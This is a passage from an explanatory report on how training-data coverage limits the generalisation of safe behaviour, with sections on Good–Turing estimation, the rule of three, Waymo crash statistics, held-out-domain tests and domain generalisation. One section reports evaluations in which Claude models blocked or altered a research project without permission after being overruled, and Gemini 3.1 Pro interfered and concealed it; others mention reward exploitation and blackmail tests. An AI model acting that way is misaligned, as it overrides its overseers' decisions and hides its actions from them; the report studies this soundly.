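The double bars denote the size of a matrix, and α, which is at most 1, measures how well the matrices are aligned. With B = R = 1 and perfect alignment (α = 1), the coefficient is 1/(6A). At A = 0.1 the coefficient is 1.67, so the theorem guarantees that the safe answer can change at least 1.67 times as fast as the ordinary one. At A = 0.2 it is 0.83, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe answer can change faster, even though the theorem's conditions hold up to about A = 0.26.

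The effect still exists at A = 0.2, but the proof is too loose to guarantee it. When the state and the action are single numbers, both problems have exact solutions. The constant is A/(1 − A²) for the ordinary controller and 1/(1 − A) for the safe one, so the ratio of the safe constant to the ordinary one is (1 + A)/A, which is 11 at A = 0.1 and 6 at A = 0.2. Slutzky and colleagues also estimated the ratio for random four-dimensional systems and found it consistently above one, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

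The exact solution also shows why the Lipschitz constant is an imperfect measure of difficulty: it depends only on the steepest stretch, however short. At A = 0.1, the safe answer changes quickly only while Q is below 0.09, then stays at K = −0.1 for every Q up to 1, the largest value allowed. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they use the constant as a stand-in and rely on earlier work for its link to generalisation.

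### Agents that copied safe and unsafe teachers

The experiments test generalisation directly. In each, an agent learns by imitating either a safe teacher or one that does the task without regard to safety. The error is the distance between the agent's output and its teacher's, so errors can be compared only within the same setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
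|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem, limited data | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| | Ignores safety | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The quadcopter had to fly to different target positions. A teacher that ignores safety can head straight for the target, but a safe one must plan a route around fixed forbidden zones. If a target moves slightly, the best route may switch from one side of a zone to the other. On unseen targets, the errors with the two safe teachers were about six and eight times the error with the teacher that ignored safety. The errors were about twice as large even on trained targets, so the safe routes were somewhat harder to copy there too.

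In the customer-records setting, the agent was a language model with 1 billion parameters and the teacher was GPT-5.2. The safe version of the teacher had extra instructions, such as warning the user about an invalid email address before going ahead. With the safe teacher, the agent's error was 57% higher on unseen tasks than on trained ones, compared with only 7% higher with the teacher that lacked those instructions. Skill in handling records carried over to new tasks much better than the precautions did, which makes this the most relevant result for the energy supplier's agent.

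The table does not show how often the agents did something dangerous, because an agent can differ from its safe teacher in harmless ways, and a single small difference can cause an accident. The experiments cover only imitation learning, and a larger model might generalise better.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on some tasks may not be enough to make agents safe on the rest, but Kutasov and colleagues report that a small set of well-reasoned conversations improved behaviour in situations quite unlike those in the conversations. Both studies found that plain demonstrations generalised poorly, even when they closely resembled the tests.

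The remaining disagreement may be partly due to differences in what the studies count as safe. Refusing to blackmail someone is right whatever the company or project, while the quadcopter's safe route depends on exactly where the target is. A records agent needs both kinds of safety. It should never send customer data to a stranger, but whether it should warn a user before saving an entry depends on the entry. Success in preventing blackmail is therefore weak evidence about precautions that vary with the task.

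Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for ways to represent tasks that simplify the link between a task and its safe execution. Training on the reasons for precautions might do this, since one principle can account for many precautions. Neither study tests this idea. A test could repeat the customer-records experiment with a teacher that explains its precautions, then measure both the error and the number of violations on unseen tasks.

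Other experiments support the claim that reasons help. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents appealed to affordability, and the second's to American values. After identical fine-tuning on the preferences, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Like the rewards in CoinRun, the cheese preferences alone did not determine which values the model should learn.

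Li and colleagues trained models on documents explaining why an AI should accept being replaced, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations. In agentic tests, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. On Qwen3-32B, however, fine-tuning without the documents worked about as well when it used much more data and the conversations included written-out reasoning. Three of the researchers also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, so this is not an independent replication, but the models are openly available for others to test.

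*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. A model trained on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AI systems behave well did better on questions similar to those scenarios. In agentic tests, however, it did no better on average than a model without this training, or even one trained on scenarios in which AI systems misbehave. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training afterwards, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that the documents work best in combination with it. That may not be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements from stories followed only by general conversations. The studies also used different documents.

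Document training can also give a model a belief that it doesn't act on, a limit that *Teaching Claude Why* anticipated. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), document training taught a model that exploiting flaws in its reward was compatible with good behaviour, and the model could defend this belief in debate. The researchers hoped the belief would prevent broader misalignment when the model learned to exploit such flaws, but it didn't. Putting the same message in the prompts during training did help.

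Reinforcement learning on good conduct may also extend coverage. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios improved results in areas the training did not cover. They work at OpenAI, so this too is a developer's claim about its own methods.

### New scenarios after the original tests

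Newer models can still behave badly in situations that the original tests did not include. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a fictional research project that aimed to remove a model's representations of introspection. The project's leaders had decided to go ahead despite an earlier objection from the agent in charge.

Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the original tests according to Kutasov and colleagues, blocked or altered the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The three Claude models told the team what they had done whenever they interfered. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11.

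These rates do not show how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would provoke failures and refined this one mainly using Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using the results to rank the models. The rates are also uncertain because they come from 20 runs. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is about 22% to 61%.

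The results also don't show that the cause was a training gap. Safety training may have included too few situations in which an agent loses an argument and has to accept the decision, or the models may have learned to take ethical concerns seriously and given them too much weight against their instructions. In the second case, more examples of ethical reasoning could make the problem worse unless they also covered when an agent should defer. Retraining a model with and without such examples would help show which explanation is right.

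## Measuring what training did not cover

How much a training gap adds to a system's overall error depends on how often the system receives inputs that its training did not cover and how often it fails on them. A test on a random split measures neither rate. Developers can estimate the frequency of these inputs from records of real use, but they have to test the model on such inputs to measure its failure rate.

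### How often something new turns up

Suppose the energy supplier gives its records agent a trial run, logs 10,000 customer requests and sorts them by kind. Good–Turing estimation, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for codebreaking in the Second World War, estimates what share of future requests will be of a kind that is not in the log:

share of new kinds ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

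If 150 kinds appear exactly once, about 150/10,000 = 1.5% of future requests will be of a new kind.

This works because a request drawn at random from the log has a 1.5% chance of being one of the 150 singletons, the only requests whose kind does not appear among the other 9,999. The next customer's request is compared with all 10,000 logged requests instead of 9,999, so its chance of being a new kind should be about the same. If kind i has probability p_i and the log holds n requests, the estimate averages Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1), while the true share averages Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n. The estimate is therefore too high on average, but by no more than 1/n.

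The formula gives the share of requests that are of unseen kinds, not the number of those kinds. The 1.5% could come from 150 kinds that each make up one request in 10,000, or from 15,000 kinds that each make up one in a million. Logging another 10,000 requests would cut the unseen share to about 0.55% in the first case and leave it almost unchanged in the second.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of request. If requests must match word for word to be the same kind, nearly every request is the only one of its kind and the estimate approaches 100%. If every request counts as "a question about an account", the estimate is zero. A useful definition groups two requests together when handling one correctly is good evidence that the agent can handle the other. Judging that takes some knowledge of the job.

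The supplier can measure the agent's current gap directly by counting the logged requests whose kind is absent from the training data. If there are 400, about 4% of use lies outside coverage. The Good–Turing formula instead estimates the share of use that would still lie outside coverage after the developers had trained the agent on the whole log.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 merges without a mistake, the supplier can be 95% confident that the agent fails in no more than about 1% of similar merges. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the supplier would need 30,000 merges without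 a mistake.

The same rule applies to kinds of input that never appeared in the test. If none of 300 test requests came from customers with two accounts, such requests could still make up 1% of use, and the agent might get all of them wrong.

Measuring rare failures takes a very large amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the driverless cars would have to complete without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

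Real fleets have failures, and most people want to know more than whether a car is no worse than a human driver. Kalra and Paddock worked out the miles needed for three claims:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given a record without failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
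| The rate, estimated to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is based on the number of deaths needed to estimate the rate to within 20%, which is (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, these would occur over 8.8 billion miles. The last row gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer, assuming they really are. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock describe even these results as optimistic because they treat the human rate as fixed and known, although it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994.

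Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has come close to 275 million miles, the smallest figure for deaths. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. But the 275 million figure applies only to a record without deaths. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), federal records list a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and another car then hit the fallen rider. The human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one too. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

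The distances the table gives for injuries are achievable, and the evidence is much stronger. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) limits the conclusion to safety "on a limited scale".

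### When the city or the season changes

Good–Turing and the rule of three both assume that observations are independent and come from the same conditions as future use. Fifty cars driving through the same storm on the same evening are closer to one trial than to fifty. The mileage calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, so after a major software update it is unclear which earlier miles still count.

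The second assumption can fail when the city changes. The IIHS average of 68% combines very different results, and neither it nor any single city's figure is a reliable forecast for a fifth city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

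Which city shows the larger reduction in crashes depends on the analysis. One edition of Waymo's own figures gives 0.58 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, against 2.04 for human drivers, and 0.88 in San Francisco, against 7.91. These are reductions of 72% and 89%, the opposite order from the IIHS results. The two analyses count different crashes over different periods. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) adds that the IIHS data end in 2024 and that Waymo raises the human injury rate by 32% to allow for unreported crashes. In Waymo's figures, its cars also had about 50% more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, which the percentage reductions do not show.

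A change of season can be worse, because the data may lack a whole condition. Waymo acknowledges that it hardly ever snows where its cars operate, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026). Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles on dry roads without a serious failure, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.3 per million miles. The company then expands to a city where a tenth of all miles are on snow, and on snow the cars fail 20 times per million miles (illustrative figures). The overall rate is now at least 2 per million miles, nearly seven times the bound. The original calculation was correct, but it applied only to dry roads.

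In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data listed no incidents with its cars at freeway construction sites in Phoenix. It seems to have recognised that a clean record over few sites does not rule out failures. A fleet that has passed only 300 such sites without an incident could still have a failure rate of one in a hundred.

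Good–Turing has the same weakness. A log from July is a poor guide to January, when customers ask about frozen pipes and winter payments. The supplier can get some idea of the error by counting how many of each month's requests are of kinds that appear in no other month.

### Holding out a whole domain

In a held-out-domain test, developers remove every example from one hospital, city, month or type of product, rather than a random set of examples. They then train on the rest and test on what they removed. Repeating this for each group shows how much performance varies between groups. But a held-out group can still closely resemble the remaining training data, so the choice of groups largely determines what the test measures.

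In the largest demonstration, *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) set up over 700 tests on three databases of materials. The models mainly had to predict a material's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. In one type of test, the researchers removed every material containing a given element, such as magnesium, from the training data. In others, they removed a whole row or column of the periodic table, or every crystal with a particular symmetry.

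Most of these tests were easy. On one database, a neural network called ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out one element, and a simpler model built from decision trees did so in 68%. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. ALIGNN also scored above 0.95 in every test that left out one of the finest symmetry groups. Crystals with different symmetries can be nearly identical. For example, slightly stretching a cubic crystal changes its symmetry, so removing all the cubic crystals leaves very similar ones in the training data.

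To find out which test materials were really unfamiliar, Li and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of them with those of the training materials. A trained network turns each material into a long list of numbers, and similar materials generally get similar lists. The researchers used UMAP to convert these lists into positions on a two-dimensional map. They then estimated the density of training data at every point by placing a small smooth hill over each training material and adding up the hills. A test material counted as covered if the density at its position was above 0.001.

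| Left out of training | Test materials that were covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 76% | Much lower R² on the other 24% |
| Oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 for some covered materials, near 0 for the rest |
| Hydrogen | 13% | R² of 0.8 on the covered materials |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% | Error lower than on the ordinary test |

The last row settles much of an earlier dispute over why models trained on simpler materials succeed on ones with five or more elements. Other researchers had presented this as an ability that emerges in large models. Li and colleagues consider it ordinary interpolation, since 92% of those materials lie close to training examples. Simple decision-tree models also succeed on these materials.

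The distinction also changes what developers should expect from more data. Enlarging the training set steadily reduced the error on materials with five or more elements. But when the training set contained no hydrogen compounds, enlarging it from about 10,000 to a million materials raised the error on those compounds fivefold. A developer who tested only on the easy groups would conclude that more of the same data helps everywhere.

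The map is a rough guide. Density matched the error on average but not closely for individual materials, and the cut-off of 0.001 is a choice. Because the map comes from the model itself, an unusual material could appear in a well-covered area if the model does not represent what is different about it. Predictions could also still be useful where coverage was low. With oxygen left out of training, ALIGNN's estimates were consistently too high but had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so they could still help a chemist rank candidates.

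Pruthi and colleagues show that test results can depend strongly on the definition of "new". They grouped sequences of string functions that do the same thing, then assigned each whole group to either training or test. Models trained only on final outputs scored 4% on the test when two sequences counted as related if their outputs matched on just 1% of inputs. The models scored 84% when the outputs had to match on 95% of inputs. Both tests nominally had no overlap with training, but the second included many sequences that did nearly the same thing as one in the training data.

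### One hospital outside the training data

In medicine, external validation means testing a model on patients from an institution that supplied none of its training data. Aguilar and colleagues measured how much performance their tumour detector lost at a new hospital, and also tested a cause of the loss. The detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random tumour image higher than a random healthy one, fell from 0.998 to 0.754. It therefore put about 2 in 1,000 such pairs in the wrong order at the original hospitals and 246 in 1,000 at the new one.

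Converting all the images to a common stain colouring reduced this to 16 in 1,000, removing about 94% of the loss. This is much better evidence that colour was responsible than a comparison of two hospitals could provide, because the researchers changed the colour and then measured the result again. The cause of the remaining loss is unknown, but the new hospital may also have differed in its patients, its scanner or how it prepared tissue.

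Testing a model at one external hospital also gives little evidence about how it will do at the next, however many images the hospital supplies, because each hospital counts as one trial. The rule of three is too crude for so few trials, but the exact 95% upper bound on the share of hospitals where the model fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of hospitals tested without a failure. If a model does well at five randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at up to 45% of all hospitals.

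### Counting combinations

Held-out tests need a model to test, whereas developers can calculate combinatorial coverage before training. It is the share of all possible pairs or triples of values that appear in the data. Suppose a driving dataset records the weather (dry, rain or snow), the light (day or night) and the road (city or freeway), and contains five kinds of scene:

| Weather | Light | Road |
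|---|---|---|
| Dry | Day | City |
| Dry | Night | City |
| Rain | Day | Freeway |
| Rain | Night | City |
| Snow | Day | City |

All seven individual values appear in the data, so checking each column separately would reveal no gaps. There are 6 possible pairs of weather and light, 6 of weather and road, and 4 of light and road. The data include 12 of these 16 pairs (75%) and 5 of the 12 possible triples (42%). The missing pairs are snow at night, snow on a freeway, a dry freeway, and a freeway at night. Adding two scenes, a snowy freeway at night and a dry freeway by day, would raise pair coverage to 100% and triple coverage to 58%.

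This measure is easy to compute and shows exactly what to collect, but it counts a pair with one example the same as a pair with 10,000. It also treats rare and common pairs alike. Weighting each pair by its frequency in use would show how much of that use the missing pairs affect. The measure covers only recorded variables, so a dataset with no construction sites could still score 100% if nobody recorded whether a site was present.

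In some tasks, whether a combination appears in training at all may matter more than exactly how often it appears. When Pruthi and colleagues built functions from random lookup tables, changing how often two functions appeared next to each other did little harm unless some pairs were missing altogether. The models were more sensitive to these changes on more realistic string functions.

### When ordinary scores predict the others

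Models' scores on ordinary test data often predict their scores on shifted data, and when they do, testing outside the distribution matters less. When researchers plot many models by their accuracy on both kinds of data, the points frequently lie near a rising line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". The two scores can still differ. If models typically lose 15 points on the shifted data, a model that improves from 80% to 90% on the ordinary test would improve from 65% to 75% on the shifted one.

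In the materials tests by Li and colleagues, ordinary test scores predicted some of the results on materials left out of training, but not others. When crystal symmetries were left out, the models ranked almost as they did on the ordinary test, with ALIGNN first. Models with better ordinary scores also did better overall when one element was left out. But for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the hardest elements, a random forest came first or second despite having the largest ordinary error of the five models on that database. A language model that read descriptions of the crystals had good ordinary scores but did worst on most missing elements. Li and colleagues suggest that this was because it received each element as a separate word, with nothing to indicate that chlorine resembles bromine.

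In this study, the line held best when training had already covered most of the supposedly new data. It is least dependable for inputs that training did not cover, which are the ones that most need a separate test.

The line can even slope downwards. In an illustrative version of the coloured digits example from the first section, colour matches the label in 90% of training images but only 10% of images in use, while shape alone gives the right answer 75% of the time in both. A model that relies on colour scores 90% on the ordinary test and 10% in use. A model that relies on shape scores lower on the ordinary test, at 75%, but still scores 75% in use.

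An upward trend across different model designs also doesn't help a developer choose between near-identical models, such as the 50 image classifiers studied by D'Amour and colleagues. Safety scores can likewise differ between familiar and distant scenarios, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did.

### When nobody outside knows the training data

All the held-out tests above require knowing what the training data contain. Developers of the largest language models rarely publish this, so a high score on a supposedly new task can mean either that the model generalises or that its training data included the questions or close copies of them.

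Suppose a share e of the test questions appeared in training, the model answers those with accuracy m, and it answers the others with accuracy g. Then

score = e × m + (1 − e) × g.

A model that saw none of the test questions in training and answers 80% of them correctly gets the same score as a model that saw 60% of the questions, answers all of those correctly, and gets only half of the others right. A larger test of the same kind would not distinguish the two models.

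Evaluators can write new questions after the model's training has ended and compare its scores on old and new questions of similar difficulty. A much lower score on the new questions suggests that the model saw the old ones in training, provided the new ones are no harder. Similar scores are weaker evidence about exposure, because a question with new wording can require the same solution as one in training. Pruthi and colleagues propose calling a combination of functions new only if no combination in training produces the same result, but an outsider can't check that without the training data.

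In their own experiment with Llama 3 8B, they had only partial knowledge of the pre-training data. They assumed it had not included the task of predicting a program's output, and supported this by testing the model on the task before fine-tuning. They also replaced the functions' names with random strings, in case the model had linked the names to answers. Fine-tuning on programs with the same function still helped, so memorised names are unlikely to explain the improvement. These checks don't show which programs were in the pre-training data.

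### What a developer, an evaluator and a court can establish

Suppose a driverless car hits a parked snowplough at night, and its owner suspects that the training data contained no such scene. The developer is best placed to check. It can search the data for snowploughs, count those shown at night, and retrain the model with more of them. For comparison, it should also do a separate retraining run with the same number of unrelated images instead. If only the added snowplough images fix the failure, a training gap is a likely cause. If the original data already held thousands of such images, the developer should look for another cause, such as a faulty sensor. With a large pretrained model, searching the data is harder and full retraining may cost too much, so even the developer may have to run a smaller experiment.

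An outside evaluator who has only the car can still show where it fails by staging the scene many times, by day and by night, with ploughs and with other parked vehicles. If the car missed 40% of ploughs at night and 1% by day, the tests would show a serious weakness and roughly how large it is. They would not show what the training data contained, because a model can also fail on scenes that its data covered. The evaluator would need the developer's records or permission to run the retraining experiment to find that out.

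A court can hear experts from both sides and order the developer to produce those records. It can also establish facts that no test of the car would reveal, such as whether the developer meant the car to drive in snow, what its engineers knew, and whether suitable images existed when they trained the model. If the training data or that version of the model has been lost, nobody can repeat the training, and the claim that missing images caused the crash would have to rest on indirect evidence.

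## Adding data, restricting use and abstaining

Suppose the driverless car's developer finds no parked snowploughs at night in the car's training data. It could respond in four ways, each requiring different knowledge. It could add such scenes and retrain the car, switch to a learning method that works better in new conditions, keep the car off snowy roads, or have the car stop whenever a scene looks unfamiliar.

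| Response | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|
| Adding data | What is missing, and the right behaviour in those cases |
| Changing the learning method | What stays the same between the training conditions and new ones |
| Restricting use | Where coverage ends, in terms that the car or its operator can check on the road |
| Abstaining | Which measurable sign of unfamiliarity goes together with errors |

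Adding data suits gaps that the developer can describe. Abstaining seems better when the developer only suspects a gap, because a detector could in principle flag a vehicle that nobody had thought of, although current detectors miss many unfamiliar inputs.

### Collecting, altering and simulating examples

In targeted collection, developers look for the missing cases. If a fleet passes a parked snowplough at night once every 200,000 miles, it would have to drive 200 million miles to record 1,000 examples (illustrative figures). A crew with a hired snowplough could record that many in a few weeks, but they would all show the same plough. Developers would get more variety for the same effort if they chose vehicles, roads and weather so that every pair of values occurred, as in the robot tasks of Wang and colleagues.

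Augmentation alters existing examples in ways that should not change the right answer, for instance by cropping, mirroring or darkening a photograph. The developer has to know that the answer stays the same. Mirroring is safe for photographs of cats, for example, but it turns a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign.

Simulation can create scenes that nobody has recorded. Developers often randomise the lighting, positions and timing, hoping that real conditions will fall within the simulated range. Anything the simulator never varies remains a possible gap in the training data.

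Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, used simulation to train driving models for a pedestrian who steps out from behind another vehicle. They turned recordings of real streets into 3D scenes, inserted the vehicle and the pedestrian, and used a rule-based driver to demonstrate the right response. They also varied how long the car had before a collision once the pedestrian became visible, from 1.1 to 2.0 seconds. After each round of training, they divided this range into four intervals, measured the failure rate in each, and allocated the next round's scenarios accordingly:

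share of new scenarios = failure rate in the interval / sum of all four failure rates.

With failure rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, for example, 400 new scenarios would be split into 160, 120, 80 and 40. (A small minimum keeps every interval in use.)

After five rounds, the ReCogDrive model's collision-free rate had risen from 39.0% to 76.5% on streets kept out of training. This test checked the paths the model planned from fixed points. On a real car, the retrained model passed the pedestrian safely in four of five attempts, compared with one of five for the original. If retraining had made no difference, five safe passes in ten attempts would still split at least this favourably about 10% of the time, so the road test is only weak confirmation.

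Luo and colleagues paired each scenario with an identical one without the pedestrian. When they left the pedestrian-free scenarios out of training, the collision-free rate rose to 94.4%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. When they included them, needless braking never exceeded 1.3%. Developers therefore need examples of when the new behaviour is wrong as well as when it is right. The models also learned only part of the intended behaviour. They slowed before reaching the other vehicle but braked too little once the pedestrian appeared.

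The same data can help one model much more than another. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, built 100 simulated near-collisions from ordinary recordings and retrained two driving models on these and real driving data. In a separate simulator, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD's fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. After retraining, UniAD planned paths much closer to the demonstrated ones, but this barely helped once its own actions affected what happened next. SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of manoeuvres, to which the researchers had added evasive ones. They suspect that this explains the difference but did not test it. They also reported SparseDrive's results from the stage of training at which it drove best, so the improvement might be smaller on a fresh test.

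*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving model that collided in 58.8% of rare situations, such as encounters with roadworks or cyclists. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen recordings cut this to 11.1%, and adding videos of rare events, with missing camera views filled in by a video generator, cut it to zero. Random recordings therefore accounted for most of the improvement. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had about 18 scenes, so adding the rare events prevented about two collisions. A survey, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), warns that better results on synthetic rare events may not reduce risk on real roads, and notes that researchers still lack a standard way to measure how many rare events such data cover.

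### When more data does not help

In *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to tell birds from cats, using upright images and images rotated by 60°. Adding training images steadily lowered the error on small unfamiliar rotations, but the error on large ones stayed high and sometimes rose. Blurred images gave similar results. In a test across artistic styles, training on more sketches and paintings quickly lowered the error on cartoons, but training on more drawings and sketches barely helped with graphical images.

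A new source does not always cause this problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another, more data lowered the error whichever collection they trained on, probably because the two looked alike.

Their explanation uses a bound similar to the one from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. For a domain outside the training mixture,

error in the new domain ≤ average training error + δ + ε + difference in labels.

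Here δ is the distance from the new domain to the closest mixture of the training domains, ε is the largest distance between the training domains themselves, and the last term covers changes in the right answer. Collecting more images from the same domains can lower the training error but does not change δ. This explains why an error stops falling, but not why it rises. The researchers attribute the rise to overfitting to the particular rotations in training.

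These experiments used small images, small networks and, in most cases, two training domains. They disprove the claim that more data always helps, but they don't show how often large pretrained models have the same problem. Pre-training lowered the error on images rotated by 135°, but the error still rose as the researchers added training images. Augmentation hurt performance when the training set was small and helped when it was large. Selecting training images that differed strongly from one another also worked better than the standard approach, especially with large training sets.

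Adding data from elsewhere can harm performance on inputs that training already covers. In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), models' error on their intended inputs rose once the training set contained many examples from another distribution. When the researchers knew which examples these were and gave the two groups equal weight, the error fell steadily instead. A developer who buys extra data should therefore record where each example came from.

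### Learning methods for new domains

Domain-generalisation algorithms train on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and try to learn what holds in all of them. Many minimise

average training error + λ × (difference between domains),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. An algorithm called CORAL compares the averages and covariances of the model's internal features across domains. Another, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. The developer does not have to describe the new domain but does have to assume that it shares whatever the training domains have in common. If every training domain shows camels only in deserts, neither algorithm would discourage a model from relying on sand.

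*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such algorithms with plain training on the pooled data. The comparison used DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets, and involved training 45,900 networks. With careful implementation and standard augmentation, plain training did about as well as the best of the algorithms. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, plain training scored 85.5%, CORAL 86.2% and IRM 83.5%, according to figures reproduced in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026).

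Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also pointed out that a developer without examples from the new domain can't tell which values of these algorithms' settings, such as λ, will work best there. Many earlier papers did not report how the values were chosen, so some of the reported gains may have come from tuning on the test domain. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the results may also have been disappointing because the extra term raises the error on the training domains by more than it lowers it elsewhere.

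Some later algorithms have done slightly better. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports gains of 0.7 points on PACS and 1.8 on photographs of wild animals. But *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites several studies in which plain training remained hard to beat, including one in which it beat all recent methods once it was better tuned. The paper also proves that information about the domain can help if the right answer depends on the domain and the model knows which domain it is in.

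In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and included models trained directly on the new domain as an upper limit on performance.

| Test (accuracy in %) | Plain training | Best specialised method | Trained on the new domain |
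|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by people, animals or cartoon characters (video and sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Faults in electric motors | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment in video clips | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal. That fits the sentiment test, but the gains on motor faults and kitchens look worthwhile. A developer would have trouble choosing a method, though, because the best one for kitchens came last on motors, below plain training. The last column shows that examples from the new domain helped far more than any change of method.

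### Restricting use

Narrowing the operating domain lowers the share of inputs that fall outside training coverage. At the earlier error rates of 1% on covered inputs and 40% on uncovered ones, the overall error rate would be 8.8% if 200 of every 1,000 inputs were uncovered. Refusing all 200 would lower it to 1%, but the system would then handle a fifth fewer inputs.

Restricting use works only if the system or its operator can tell when an input is outside the boundary. Under the same written restriction, if they recognise 90% of the uncovered inputs, 20 get through among 820 accepted inputs, and the error rate is about 2%. If they recognise only half, 100 get through among 900, and the error rate is 5.3%.

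Some boundaries are easy to check. A car can compare its position with a map of permitted streets, and a hospital can read the scanner model from an image file before passing the image to a diagnostic system. Checking for snow on the road is harder because the car may have to rely on the same cameras and software that work poorly in snow. A hospital could stop using the first section's lung-cancer model on patients with pneumonia, but some patients' pneumonia won't have been diagnosed yet.

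Conditions can also change during use. If it starts snowing halfway through a journey, the car must at least find a safe place to stop while driving in conditions that its training did not cover. The restriction therefore needs a fallback that the developer has tested outside the normal operating domain.

### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

A detector scores how unfamiliar each input seems. A simple detector uses the classifier's highest probability and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. Others measure the distance between the model's internal representation of the input and those of the nearest training examples. The system answers if the score is on the familiar side of a threshold and otherwise refuses or asks a person. Developers commonly set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar inputs, because this requires no unfamiliar examples.

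Suppose the plant app from the first section, which can name only European species, receives 10,000 photographs, 500 of which show species from elsewhere. It names 99% of the European plants correctly and gets all the others wrong. These figures and the detector's figures below are illustrative.

| Threshold | European plants refused | Other plants missed | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 500 | 595 |
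| Accepts 95% of European plants | 475 | 300 | 390 |
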